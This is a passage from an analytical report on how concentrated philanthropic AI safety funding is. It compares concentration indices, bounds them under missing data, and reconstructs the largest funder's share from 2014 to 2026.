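The squares of the eight amounts add up to 165,970, and dividing by 554² gives an HHI of 0.541. Coefficient Giving's row alone contributes 160,000 of that sum, or 96%. When one funder dominates a field, the HHI is therefore only slightly larger than the square of the top share and adds little information beyond it.

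Raising e to the power of the entropy H converts it to an effective number of funders, which is easier to interpret. Here the result is 2.8, compared with 1.8 from the HHI. Both formulas would give 8 if all eight funders gave the same amount. They differ because the HHI squares each share, which leaves small shares with almost no weight, while entropy gives them more. Anyone who reports an effective number should say which formula it came from.

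### Where each index misleads

The top share does not show how the rest of the money is divided. If one donor supplies half of a field's funding and a second donor supplies the other half, the effective number of donors is 2.0. If the other half comes from 50 donors who give 1% each, the effective number is 3.9. The top share is 50% in both cases, but a project that the largest donor rejects has one other donor to apply to in the first case and 50 in the second.

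The effective number has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how much a field depends on its largest donor. A field with four equal donors has an HHI of 0.25, and so does a field where one donor gives half the money and very many tiny donors give the rest. Both have an effective number of 4, but losing the largest donor would cost the first field a quarter of its money and the second field half.

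CR4 is the easiest index to compute after the top share, because it needs only the four largest funders' amounts and the total. Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, tested on a selection of datasets whether CR4 could replace the HHI, and found that the two indices can rank the same cases differently. For example, if four donors each give 24% of a field's money and a fifth gives 4%, CR4 is 96%, slightly above the 95% in the 2025 table, but the HHI is only 0.23, less than half the HHI in that table.

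The Gini coefficient is the least suitable of the six for this purpose. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, uses it alongside the HHI, in a form that compares every pair of amounts. This form measures inequality among the funders on the list, but ignores how many there are. The Gini is 0 whether two donors each give half of the money or a hundred donors each give 1%.

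The Gini can also rise when money becomes less concentrated. The next table adds $100 million from small donors to the 2025 figures, first as 100 donors giving $1 million each and then as 1,000 donors giving $100,000 each.

| Index | Eight grantmakers | With 100 small donors | With 1,000 smaller donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1 | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| CR4 | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| HHI | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
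| Effective number from HHI | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Effective number from entropy | 2.8 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Gini | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The Gini coefficient has risen even though the field now depends less on its largest funder, because there are now many small donations alongside a very large one. Searching more thoroughly for small donors would also raise the measured Gini with each one found.

Entropy moves in the right direction, but it is very sensitive to the number of small donors, which is the figure a compiler is least likely to know. Neither the HHI nor the top share changes between the last two columns. The HHI is therefore the better basis for an effective number while records of small donors are so poor.

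### Antitrust thresholds

These results can be compared with the HHI thresholds used in U.S. merger review. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission uses whole percentages, so a market with a single firm scores 10,000 instead of 1. It classifies a market above 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale used here, as "highly concentrated". Six equal firms score just under that threshold and five score above it. The guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either the market is highly concentrated or the merged firm has more than 30% of it.

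The 2025 table scores about 5,400 points, three times the threshold. That comparison means very little, because the agencies wanted a test for whether a merger would leave customers with too few sellers. Unlike those customers, a grantee can take money from several donors for the same project, and it doesn't pay more when there are fewer of them. Five equal donors would count as highly concentrated under this rule, even though many nonprofits would welcome having that many.

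The US antitrust agencies' HHI threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. In 2023 the agencies returned it to an earlier standard of 1,800 because they thought that figure fitted the law and the risks better. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes that the Trump administration kept the 2023 version. A field with an HHI of 0.20, or 2,000 on the agencies' scale, would therefore have changed category in 2023 even if its donors' giving had stayed the same.

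Two other parts of the guidelines are more useful for studying donors. The guidelines require the market to be defined before shares are measured, and the equivalent step for donors is choosing the field total. They also allow agencies to simply count the significant competitors when shares are hard to measure or there is a large gap between the leading firms and the rest. In the 2025 table, four grantmakers directed at least $30 million each, and that count would stay the same despite fairly large errors in the amounts.

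### Testing the result

#### Corrections to the table

By 1 November 2026, Manifund had raised its figures for Coefficient Giving to $409 million and for AISTOF to about $15 million. It had also cut its figure for LTFF to $1.2 million, less than half of the earlier guess. These revisions bring the total to $566 million but leave the top share at 72% and the HHI at 0.54.

Overlaps between small funders also have little effect on the concentration figures. AISTOF's account on Manifund's platform shows $1.75 million of grants in 2025. Subtracting that amount from Manifund's row, to avoid counting it twice, raises the top share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

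A compiler may also find that the same donor supplied the money in two rows, which should then be merged. Merging funders with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If all the money in AISTOF's and Manifund's rows came from one donor, merging them would add 0.0004. If Longview's $60 million came from the same donor as Coefficient Giving's $400 million, merging them would add 0.16 and reduce the effective number to 1.4. It is therefore worth checking whether Longview's donors are distinct from Coefficient Giving's, but not who supplied the money in the smallest rows.

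#### Missing donors

The table omits some funders. It has no row for the Future of Life Institute, which lists eight grants totaling $7.1 million for 2025. The November version has a row for the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, but no 2025 figure. The foundation reports deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months, probably some of it in 2025.

There are also many smaller donors. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post for a funding database that Manifund released in August 2026, counts over 700 funders. That number can't be added directly to the table, because the database goes back to 2003 and includes many grants for other causes, such as animal welfare. Manifund also warns that AI did most of the sorting by cause and may have made mistakes.

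The $100 million of small donations in the table above is therefore a test value, not an estimate. If it were accurate, Manifund would have missed more than 15% of the field. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to 61%, a large change, but it would still direct most of the money. For its share to fall below 50%, donors missing from the data would have to give at least $246 million, more than the other seven listed grantmakers combined.

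#### The field without its largest funder

Removing Coefficient Giving leaves $154 million. Longview has 39% of that, the HHI is 0.25 and the effective number is 4.0.

This roughly describes the field for a project that the largest funder will not support. The funders it can approach are closer to each other in size, but it has 72% less money to compete for. The effective number alone would make the project seem better placed than others, so it has to appear beside the dollar total. Even four may be too high, because these funders also exclude some projects.

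Comparing the HHI with and without the largest funder also helps when that funder is growing quickly. If its giving doubles and everyone else's stays the same, the HHI for the whole field rises, while the HHI for the rest doesn't change. Someone who reports only the whole-field HHI can't tell this growth apart from smaller funders closing down.

### Bounds when some money has no name attached

Sometimes the total is known but part of it can't be matched to a funder. Let u be the unidentified fraction of the total, and let K be the sum of the identified funders' squared shares, where each share is a fraction of the full total.

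Splitting a sum of money among more funders always lowers its contribution to the HHI. If n equal donors supply u, they contribute n(u/n)² = u²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The lowest possible HHI is therefore K.

If the unidentified money came from funders that are not yet on the list, the highest possible contribution is u², when a single donor supplied all of it. But some of it may have come from a listed funder under another name, for example through a donor-advised fund. The HHI is then highest if all of it came from the largest. By the merger formula, the full range is

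K ≤ HHI ≤ K + 2s₁u + u²

Applied to the 2025 table with an extra $100 million of unknown origin, these formulas give the following results.

| Source of the unidentified $100m | CR1 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many small donors | 61% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| One donor not on the list | 61% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| The largest listed funder | 76% | 0.60 | 1.7 |

The concentration figures depend heavily on whether the undisclosed money came from the largest funder, and hardly at all on how many new donors supplied it. A compiler with limited time should look for undisclosed grants from Good Ventures before trying to identify the other donors.

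The range shrinks if the compiler knows the largest amount that an unlisted funder could have given. If none of them supplied more than a fraction m of the total, the squares of their shares add up to at most m × u. For example, if no unlisted funder gave over $30 million, the HHI lies between 0.388 and 0.395, and the effective number is 2.5 or 2.6.

Economists have worked for decades on measuring concentration with incomplete data, because firms often keep their sales secret. Naldi and Flamini (2014), in *Interval estimation of the herfindahl-hirschman index under incomplete market information*, derive two rigorous bounds on the index for markets where only the largest shares are known. Nauenberg, Basu and Chand (1997), in *Hirschman-Herfindahl index determination under incomplete information*, give a formula for estimating how much the unattributed part of the market adds to the index.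 *Simulation of a Hirschman-Herfindahl index without complete market share information* (2004) fits a statistical model to surveys of healthcare markets, where respondents can reliably recall only the largest three or four firms.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about chokepoints in the AI supply chain, uses the simplest convention. It keeps the unidentified part in the total but doesn't square it, which gives the lower bound K. This is a sensible default for AI safety funding too, provided the result is labelled as a minimum.

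Even Todd's claim that more than 50% comes from one source is enough to bound the HHI without data on any other donor. If s₁ is above 0.5, the HHI is above 0.25, so the effective number of donors is below 4.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Bounds show what is possible. A simulation shows what is likely, if the compiler is willing to say how likely each input is. It has four steps:

1. Give each uncertain amount a range.
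2. Draw a random value from every range, add up the total and compute the indices.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times or more.
4. Sort the results and report the interval that contains the middle 90%.

Plausible ranges for 2025 are below. Some of the limits come from records and others are judgements, which a reader can replace.

| Input | Range ($m) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 324–409 | Its main AI fund alone, or that fund plus Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities |
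| Longview | 40–75 | The upper limit is its reported total for all causes; the lower limit is a judgement |
| SFF | 28–35 | Organisations working clearly on AI, or the whole round |
| Macroscopic | 15–30 | It also funds animal welfare and other causes |
| AISTOF | 5–20 | Estimates have varied, and few grants are itemised |
| Unlisted small donors | 0–100 | A judgement |

Schmidt Sciences is fixed at $10 million, Manifund at $4 million after removing the overlap with AISTOF, and LTFF at $1 million. The draws are independent, and every value within a range is equally likely.

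The median top share is 66%, with 90% of draws between 60% and 73%. The median effective number is 2.2, with 90% of draws between 1.8 and 2.7. The bulletin's 72% is near the top of the 60% to 73% interval because the bulletin counts both of Coefficient Giving's funds in full and includes no unlisted donors.

Roughly three quarters of the variation comes from the unlisted donors, so finding them would narrow the interval most. Coefficient Giving's range contributes most of the rest, and it may be too narrow because its upper limit includes only published grants and the published lists keep changing. The 2025 total for Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks of September 2026, apparently because some grants were given new dates or categories.

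The independence assumption also makes the interval too narrow. If Manifund tended to include too much work outside AI safety for Longview, SFF and Macroscopic, all three amounts would be too high. A simulation can account for this by drawing one random number for the shared error and using it to adjust all three rows.

A more basic objection is that the records give no reason to think every value in a range is equally likely. *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (2025) makes this objection to filling in incomes known only within brackets. Any rule for choosing a value inside a bracket adds an assumption that the data can't verify. The paper instead calculates the highest and lowest values an inequality index could take.

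The top share is lowest, at 54%, if Coefficient Giving is at the bottom of its range and everyone else is at the top. It is highest, at 80%, in the opposite case. These limits are too wide to be a good estimate, since they require every error to push the share in the same direction, but they show that the largest grantmaker's share stays above half for any combination of values within these ranges.

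The same is not true of the largest donor, Good Ventures. If it supplied four fifths of Coefficient Giving's AI money, its median share would be 53%, with a 90% interval from 48% to 58%. The claim that one donor supplies more than half would then be more likely true than false for 2025, but still uncertain.

### How researchers use these indices on grants

Researchers who study science funding have long used measures like these, but usually to measure how unequally money is spread among recipients. A typical example, *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (2015), follows three decades of grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Grants became fewer and larger after 2001, and the Gini coefficient rose over time, particularly among institutions. The dataset has only one funder, so a concentration index across funders would have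 been 1 throughout.

*Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026) finds a Gini of 0.70 for the number of projects per region in Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme. The 2025 table of AI safety grantmakers has almost the same Gini but a very different distribution. The paper fits a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with many small values and a few very large ones. With that curve and 300 regions, the effective number of regions would be about 36, compared with an effective number of 1.8 for the AI safety grantmakers.

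*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) examines how the funding of Québec's researchers from 1998 to 2012 relates to their publications and citations. It is also about recipients, but its introduction reports that six provincial and national research councils supplied 70.5% of external research funding in the province. The HHI would be lowest, at 0.083, if all six gave equal amounts and the rest came from countless tiny sources, so the effective number of funders was at most 12. In AI safety, a single grantmaker directed about the same share of the funding in the 2025 table as those six councils supplied together.

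Findings about concentration among recipients don't apply to concentration among funders. A study showing that large grants to a few researchers produce less per dollar is evidence about how to divide a budget, and a single donor could act on it by making more grants. One organisation can spread its grants widely while every recipient still depends on it. Coefficient Giving's two funds, for example, list 232 grants for 2025.

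### What to report

Three indices, a range and a definition cover most needs. For 2025 they would look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| CR1 | 72% |
| CR4 | 95% |
| Effective number, from the HHI | 1.8 |
| Range (90% of draws) | CR1 60–73%; effective number 1.8–2.7 |
| Definition | Philanthropic AI safety grants by grantmaker, from Manifund's mid-2026 table; overlaps not removed and unlisted funders left out, except in the range |

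CR1 belongs first because it is the figure people quote and the easiest to check. CR4 shows whether much of the money comes from outside a small group, and the effective number of donors allows comparison with other fields. In a one-sentence summary, "about two thirds, and probably between 60% and 73%" is better than "72%", which is more precise than the data allow.

A version computed by donor needs its own row of results, with the assumption about Coefficient Giving's outside money stated next to it. The Gini coefficient can be left out. Entropy is worth adding only for a dataset that records small donors well, such as a single platform's ledger.

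## The largest funder's share, 2014 to 2022

Nobody published a list of funders and amounts for these years like Manifund's for 2025, so the early series relies on three estimates that use different methods. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up what organisations spent from 2014 to 2016 and forecasts 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts AI funding in 2019 at about $40 million. McAleese counts published grants, with annual amounts for the main funders from 2022 in the text and earlier years in a chart.

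The shares in the table below are percentages of the total excluding companies. A dash marks a figure missing from the written estimates.

| Year | Source and method | Total ($m) | Without companies ($m) | Largest funder's share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism: recipients' spending | 1.8 | 1.8 | — | Donors |
| 2015 | Same | 3.3 | 2.6 | — | Donors; awards not yet spent |
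| 2016 | Same | 6.6 | 5.0 | 38% (Elon Musk), partly reconstructed | Most donors; awards not yet spent |
| 2017 | Same, but a forecast | 9.1 | 7.0 | — | Donors; grants announced after January |
| 2018 | No estimate | — | — | — | — |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours: three-year average of Open Philanthropy's grants, plus a guess for others | 40 | 40 | About 75% (Open Philanthropy) | Donors outside effective altruism |
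| 2020 | Range from the philosopher Toby Ord, which McAleese cites | 10–50 | — | — | Donors |
| 2021 | No total in McAleese's text | — | — | — | — |
| 2022 | McAleese: published grants of the main funds | 85, or 117 with FTX | 85, or 117 with FTX | 86%, or 62% with FTX (Open Philanthropy) | Smaller funds and individual donors |

The later rows show Open Philanthropy's share as a grantmaker, and Good Ventures' share as a donor was probably close to it.

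The first four rows differ from the rest because they use data from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which listed recipients and tried to record money when researchers spent it. In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of two recipients: MIRI, which spent $0.95 million on AI safety, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which spent $0.8 million. MIRI's 54% is therefore a recipient's share of spending, not a funder's share, and doesn't show who funded MIRI.

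The 2017 forecast dates from 1 February, a month before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and includes only $450,000 for OpenAI's safety researchers. One of the estimate's charts shows $10.5 million for 2017 instead of $9.1 million, partly because it adds a rough guess of $1 million for rationality training.

### Musk's gift and the first grant round

In January 2015, Galef announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* that Musk had decided to give $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift was about twice what the whole field spent in 2014 and 2015 combined.

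The Future of Life Institute used part of the money for an open competition. It planned to award about $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy, which contributed another $1,186,000. By August the institute had chosen 37 teams to receive a total of $7 million (Future of Life Institute, 2015). If Musk paid for everything that Open Philanthropy didn't, he supplied about $5.8 million, or 83% of the round.

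His share of the field's funding in 2015 depends on when his money is counted. The table below uses the $2.45 million from other sources that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spent as a stand-in for all other donations.

| When the money counts | Musk ($m) | All donors ($m) | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| When he announced the gift | 10 | 13.6 | 73% |
| When the institute awarded the grants | 5.8 | 9.5 | 62% |
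| When researchers spent it | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4% |

The last rule moves most of Musk's money into later years. The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that the competition's winners spent none of their awards in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest afterwards.

Its spreadsheet also shows which projects received the institute's grants, so part of the 2016 total can be traced to donors. Those projects spent about $2.25 million that year, including $500,000 at a new AI strategy centre, a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) names Musk and Open Philanthropy as the funders of a £1 million grant to the two universities.

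Applying the 83% to the $2.25 million puts Musk's contribution at about $1.9 million, or 38% of spending outside companies. He was very likely the largest donor on this measure, because even someone who had paid for all $1.75 million of MIRI's regular technical work would have given less.

The calculation assumes that the two donors' money was mixed evenly across the 37 teams. Open Philanthropy (2017) later reviewed which projects it had been responsible for funding. It would also be reasonable to credit Open Philanthropy with those projects and Musk with the rest, but this could hardly change the result, because Open Philanthropy supplied only a sixth of the round.

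### Open Philanthropy's first large grants

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) dates Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk to March 2015, when Open Philanthropy named it a priority cause. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the institute's grant competition was only 9% of AI safety donations in 2015, counting each gift in the year the donor announced it.

Open Philanthropy's share rose abruptly in 2016. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports a $5.5 million grant to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by computer scientist Stuart Russell. The grant was Open Philanthropy's largest for AI safety until then, and almost equaled what everyone, companies included, spent on AI safety that year.

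If Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to Russell's group counts in full when approved, Open Philanthropy supplied about two thirds of the new money in 2016. The rest is the $2.7 million that other organisations spent from sources other than the 2015 competition. If the grant counts only as the group spends it, it adds very little to the 2016 total. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the group spent $50,000 in 2016 and would spend $500,000 in 2017. At the 2017 rate, the grant would last eleven years.

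Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in 2016 measured by commitments, but Musk was the largest measured by spending. A series that uses spending for the first few years and commitments afterwards will show Open Philanthropy suddenly becoming the largest funder when the method changes.

### The 2019 estimate

80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 to smooth out large multi-year awards. It guessed that other donors gave a combined $30 million a year to AI, biosecurity, movement-building and similar causes, based on adding up giving by the medium-sized donors the post's author knew of and rounding up a bit. It then divided this sum roughly among those causes. 80,000 Hours calls the figures "extremely rough estimates" and says nobody involved had checked them.

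The source doesn't give Open Philanthropy's share, but it can be estimated from the figures. Other donors gave $30 million to a set of causes that received about $120 million in all, so they supplied about a quarter of the money. If they also supplied a quarter of the $40 million that went to AI, they gave $10 million and Open Philanthropy gave the remaining $30 million, or 75%.

Other donors may have given a larger or smaller share of their money to AI than this. If half of their $30 million went to AI, Open Philanthropy's share was 63%. It would fall below 50% only if more than two thirds of that money did, which seems unlikely because the same $30 million also had to cover movement-building and biosecurity.

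McAleese's running total of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, about $336 million since it began, offers a partial check. If that total ends with 2023, subtracting $46 million for 2023 and $73 million for 2022 leaves $217 million for 2015 to 2021, or $31 million a year. That is close to the $30 million a year implied for 2017 to 2019, although a seven-year average could hide substantial growth.

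The 75% also depends on the OpenAI grant. If 80,000 Hours included it in the average, it accounts for $10 million of Open Philanthropy's $30 million a year. Without it, Open Philanthropy supplied $20 million of a total of $30 million, or 67%.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its first grants in 2019, but this probably changed the funding records more than the amount of funding. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Tallinn was already funding a grants programme through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017. He was presumably one of the medium-sized donors in the 2019 guess. A data series built from grantmakers' lists would show a new funder in 2019 and a small fall in Open Philanthropy's share, even if Tallinn gave the same amount as before.

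The fall would be small in any case. In mid-2023 McAleese put SFF's AI safety grants since 2019 at about $30 million, including roughly $7 million from 2022 and $13 million from the first round of 2023. That leaves $10 million for 2019 to 2021. His later figures, $53 million in total and $30 million for 2023, leave $16 million for the same three years. SFF therefore gave AI safety about $3 million to $5 million a year over that period. Adding $5 million of entirely new money to the 2019 estimate would cut Open Philanthropy's share from 75% to 67%.

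### Buterin's cryptocurrency gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that McAleese values at $665 million. That is about twice the total Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety up to 2023. McAleese leaves the gift out of his chart, which is sensible for a chart of annual funding, but the chart therefore can't show who the largest donor was in 2021.

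Estimating the shares for 2021 requires an assumption about how much Open Philanthropy gave each year. If it gave $30 million a year from 2017 to 2019 and about $7 million before that, $120 million of the $217 million remains for 2020 and 2021, an average of $60 million a year. The actual amounts could have differed between the two years, since one 2021 grant to Russell's group was worth $11 million over five years.

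The table below combines the $60 million with $6 million from SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an anonymous cryptocurrency donor's $15.6 million gift to MIRI, and Buterin's $4 million gift to MIRI. Buterin's share includes this gift.

| How the $665m gift counts in 2021 | Amount ($m) | Buterin's share | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, when received | 665 | 89% | 8% |
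| At $300m, if the coins sold for less than half their listed value | 300 | 79% | 16% |
| The $300m spread over ten years | 30 | 29% | 52% |
| As the institute grants it out, if it granted $5m | 5 | 10% | 66% |

The second and third rows are based on a guess by a commenter on McAleese's post that the institute might raise $300 million from the coins and spend it over a decade. The commenter also doubted that it would manage to spend $30 million a year. The $5 million in the last row is McAleese's estimate of what the institute gave in 2024, so it may be too high for 2021.

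Buterin is the largest funder in the top two rows, and Open Philanthropy is the largest in the bottom two. The top row doesn't depend much on the $60 million. Even if Open Philanthropy had given all of its 2015 to 2021 AI safety funding in 2021, Buterin's share at the full value would still be over 70%.

For most purposes, it is better to count the money when the institute grants it out, because researchers can't be paid from coins the institute still holds. This also avoids guessing how much of the gift was for AI safety, since the institute works on other issues too, such as campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. Buterin still counts as the donor, but in the years when the institute makes the grants. The unspent balance belongs on a separate line, because a field with several hundred million dollars in reserve is less exposed to the loss of its largest annual funder than its annual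 shares suggest.

### The FTX Future Fund

For 2022, McAleese's mid-2023 post lists about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from SFF and $5 million from LTFF, a total of $85 million. It also lists two figures for the FTX Future Fund, about $20 million from February to June and about $32 million up to 1 August. The second includes the first, so adding them would count the $20 million twice.

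| FTX money counted | Amount ($m) | Field total ($m) | Open Philanthropy's share | FTX's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85 | 86% | 0% | 1.3 |
| Half of the August figure | 16 | 101 | 72% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Grants to June | 20 | 105 | 70% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Grants to 1 August | 32 | 117 | 62% | 27% | 2.1 |

Open Philanthropy provided 40% of LTFF's income in 2022. Attributing the same percentage of LTFF's grants to Open Philanthropy raises its share of funding by about two percentage points in every row.

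The right row depends on how three groups of FTX grants are counted. The first is money the fund promised but never paid. It belongs in the 2022 commitments, because grantees made plans around it, but not in the payments.

The second is money that grantees received and later returned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and McAleese notes that grantees had to return many donations made after 11 August. Suppose a research group received $1 million from FTX in September, returned it the following year and then got $1 million from Open Philanthropy to replace it. The group had only $1 million to spend, all of it from Open Philanthropy. The cleanest way to record this is to delete the FTX grant from the 2022 payments but keep it in the 2022 commitments. Entering the repayment as a negative donation in 2023 would make that year's total meaningless.

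McAleese leaves out the third group, money promised after 1 August, so his $32 million is too low as a measure of what FTX promised. It may also be too high as a measure of what grantees kept. Open Philanthropy's share is between 62% and 86% when counting only the FTX money that grantees kept. It is probably nearer 62%, because the August cut-off already excludes the grants most likely to be returned, but it would be higher if many of the earlier promises went unpaid.

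Open Philanthropy's share remains at least half under any plausible correction. For it to fall below half, FTX would have had to give $61 million to AI safety, almost double McAleese's figure.

The fund's collapse also reduced the money expected for future grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that expected funding for long-term causes fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This money can't be counted in any past year's share, but its loss affected other funders. LTFF raised its standard for funding at the end of 2022 because less money was available overall, and its managers calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

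### How much depends on a single gift

Removing the largest gift and recalculating shows how firm each early share is.

| Year and counting rule | Largest funder's share | Gift removed | Largest share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, gifts when announced | Musk, 73% | His $10m gift | Unknown |
| 2016, spending | Musk, 38% | The same gift | Unknown |
| 2016, commitments | Open Philanthropy, about 67% | $5.5m to the Berkeley group | Unknown |
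| 2019, three-year average | Open Philanthropy, about 75% | $30m to OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, 67% |
| 2021, gifts when received | Buterin, 89% | His $665m gift | Open Philanthropy, about 70% |

The shares for 2015 and 2016 each reflect one donor's decision. They help explain how the field grew, but drawing a trend line through them would be a mistake. The 2021 share also depends on one gift. Without that gift, the share is 70%, but this figure still relies on an assumed amount for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy probably gave most of the funding in 2019, but the 75% figure is based on a guess about how much everyone else gave.

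Open Philanthropy's share is most robust for 2022. With all $32 million from FTX in the total, the share would fall to half if $29 million of Open Philanthropy's grants, about 17 of average size, shouldn't count as AI safety. It would also fall to half if the data missed $29 million from other donors, but McAleese estimated that individual donors gave only a million or two a year.

Filling in the blank years, 2018, 2020 and 2021, requires new data. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) has a more recent annual series, but its AI breakdown includes only Open Philanthropy's grants, so a share calculated from it would be 100% every year. Manifund's Trace database is more promising because it combines the archived FTX grants list, the Future of Life Institute's tax filings and a record of Tallinn's own donations. However, it also draws on the Donations List Website, whose data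 Naik describes as preliminary. Anyone filling in those years should check the largest grants by hand, since the field is small enough that one wrong entry could change which funder ranks first.

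## The largest funder's share, 2023 to 2026

### 2023

McAleese counted about $46 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy's share of that combined total was 61%. Including $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lowers the share to 57%, and crediting Open Philanthropy with the part of LTFF's grants that it funded raises it to between 59% and 61%.

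Even 61% is slightly below the lowest estimate for 2022. Open Philanthropy gave $27 million less in 2023 than in 2022, while SFF gave more than four times what it had given the year before. If SFF had given $7 million again, Open Philanthropy's share in 2023 would have been about 80%. The low figure therefore reflects unusually high giving by SFF, whose AI safety grants fell to $13.2 million in 2024.

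The 57% could be too low or too high. McAleese used the public grants database, which for 2024 shows far less than Open Philanthropy's own total. If the 2023 count is too low by the same proportion, Open Philanthropy gave about $122 million and its share was 78%. But the three-funder total leaves out Longview Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute's own grants and several smaller sources. If these gave $20 million together, the share was 46%. The $20 million is a guess, but $12 million would be enough to bring the share below half.

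### 2024: one year, several answers

McAleese's table for 2024 has nine rows.

| Source | 2024 ($m) | Share | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | 57.2% | Philanthropic |
| SFF | 13.2 | 11.9% | Philanthropic |
| National Science Foundation, safe learning systems programme | 10.0 | 9.0% | Mostly government |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | 8.9% | Mostly company |
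| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | 4.5% | Philanthropic |
| LTFF | 4.0 | 3.6% | Philanthropic |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | 2.7% | Company and philanthropic |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 1.3% | Philanthropic |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.9% | Assumed philanthropic |
| **Total** | **111.2** | **100%** | |

Todd's claim was only about philanthropy, so a fair comparison leaves out grants from the National Science Foundation, OpenAI and the AI Safety Fund. That reduces the total to $88.3 million and raises Open Philanthropy's share to 72%.

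Dropping whole rows is a little crude, because some rows mix philanthropic money with government or company money. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend over two years, and philanthropists pay into the AI Safety Fund alongside companies. OpenAI's nonprofit also made safety grants that year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. Someone who classifies funders by legal form would keep that money in the philanthropic total. None of these corrections changes the 72% figure by more than three percentage points.

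Missing funders matter more, because the table has no row for Longview or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, so the 2024 total was roughly $30 million or less. AISTOF may have added about $10 million.

Open Philanthropy's own figure is $168 million, which probably differs from McAleese's mainly because it covers more fieldbuilding and includes grants added to the database late. The largest funder's share depends on which of these figures are used together.

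| Open Philanthropy's grants ($m) | Other funders counted | Total ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.6 | All of McAleese's rows | 111.2 | 57% |
| 63.6 | His philanthropic rows | 88.3 | 72% |
| 63.6 | The same, plus $40m for Longview and AISTOF | 128.3 | 50% |
| 168 | His philanthropic rows | 192.7 | 87% |
| 168 | The same, plus $40m for Longview and AISTOF | 232.7 | 72% |

The 87% figure comes from comparing a broad count of the largest funder's spending with a narrow and incomplete count of everyone else's. The 50% figure has the opposite problem, since it compares a narrow count for the largest funder with a broad one for everyone else. The last row counts funders most consistently, and its agreement with the second row is a coincidence. Its estimate may still be a little high, because McAleese applied a stricter definition to SFF and LTFF than Open Philanthropy did to itself.

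If outside donors supplied about 15% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money, as they did across all its causes that year, Good Ventures' share of the $232.7 million was 61%. This is consistent with Todd's figure of "more than 50%".

### A total three times as large

One of the funder's own comparisons doesn't fit any of these rows. In its October 2025 appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate causes in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives an AI safety total of $450 million to $750 million, of which the funder's $168 million would be 22% to 37%.

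For this to be right, other donors must have given at least $282 million. McAleese's other philanthropic rows total about $65 million, including the extra $40 million. The remaining $217 million would have to come from seven more funders the size of Longview, and these records list no such funders.

A wider definition is the most likely explanation. A total for "AI safety and security" could include policy work, which the $168 million may leave out, and perhaps grants on current harms from foundations with little interest in extreme risks. In that case the 22% to 37% is too low, because it divides a narrow figure for one funder by a broad total for all funders. If the total was $450 million, half would be $225 million, which is $57 million more than the $168 million the funder reports. Its policy grants might cover that difference. If the total was $750 million, half would be $375 million,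 which is more than the funder reports even for 2025, so it can't have supplied a majority.

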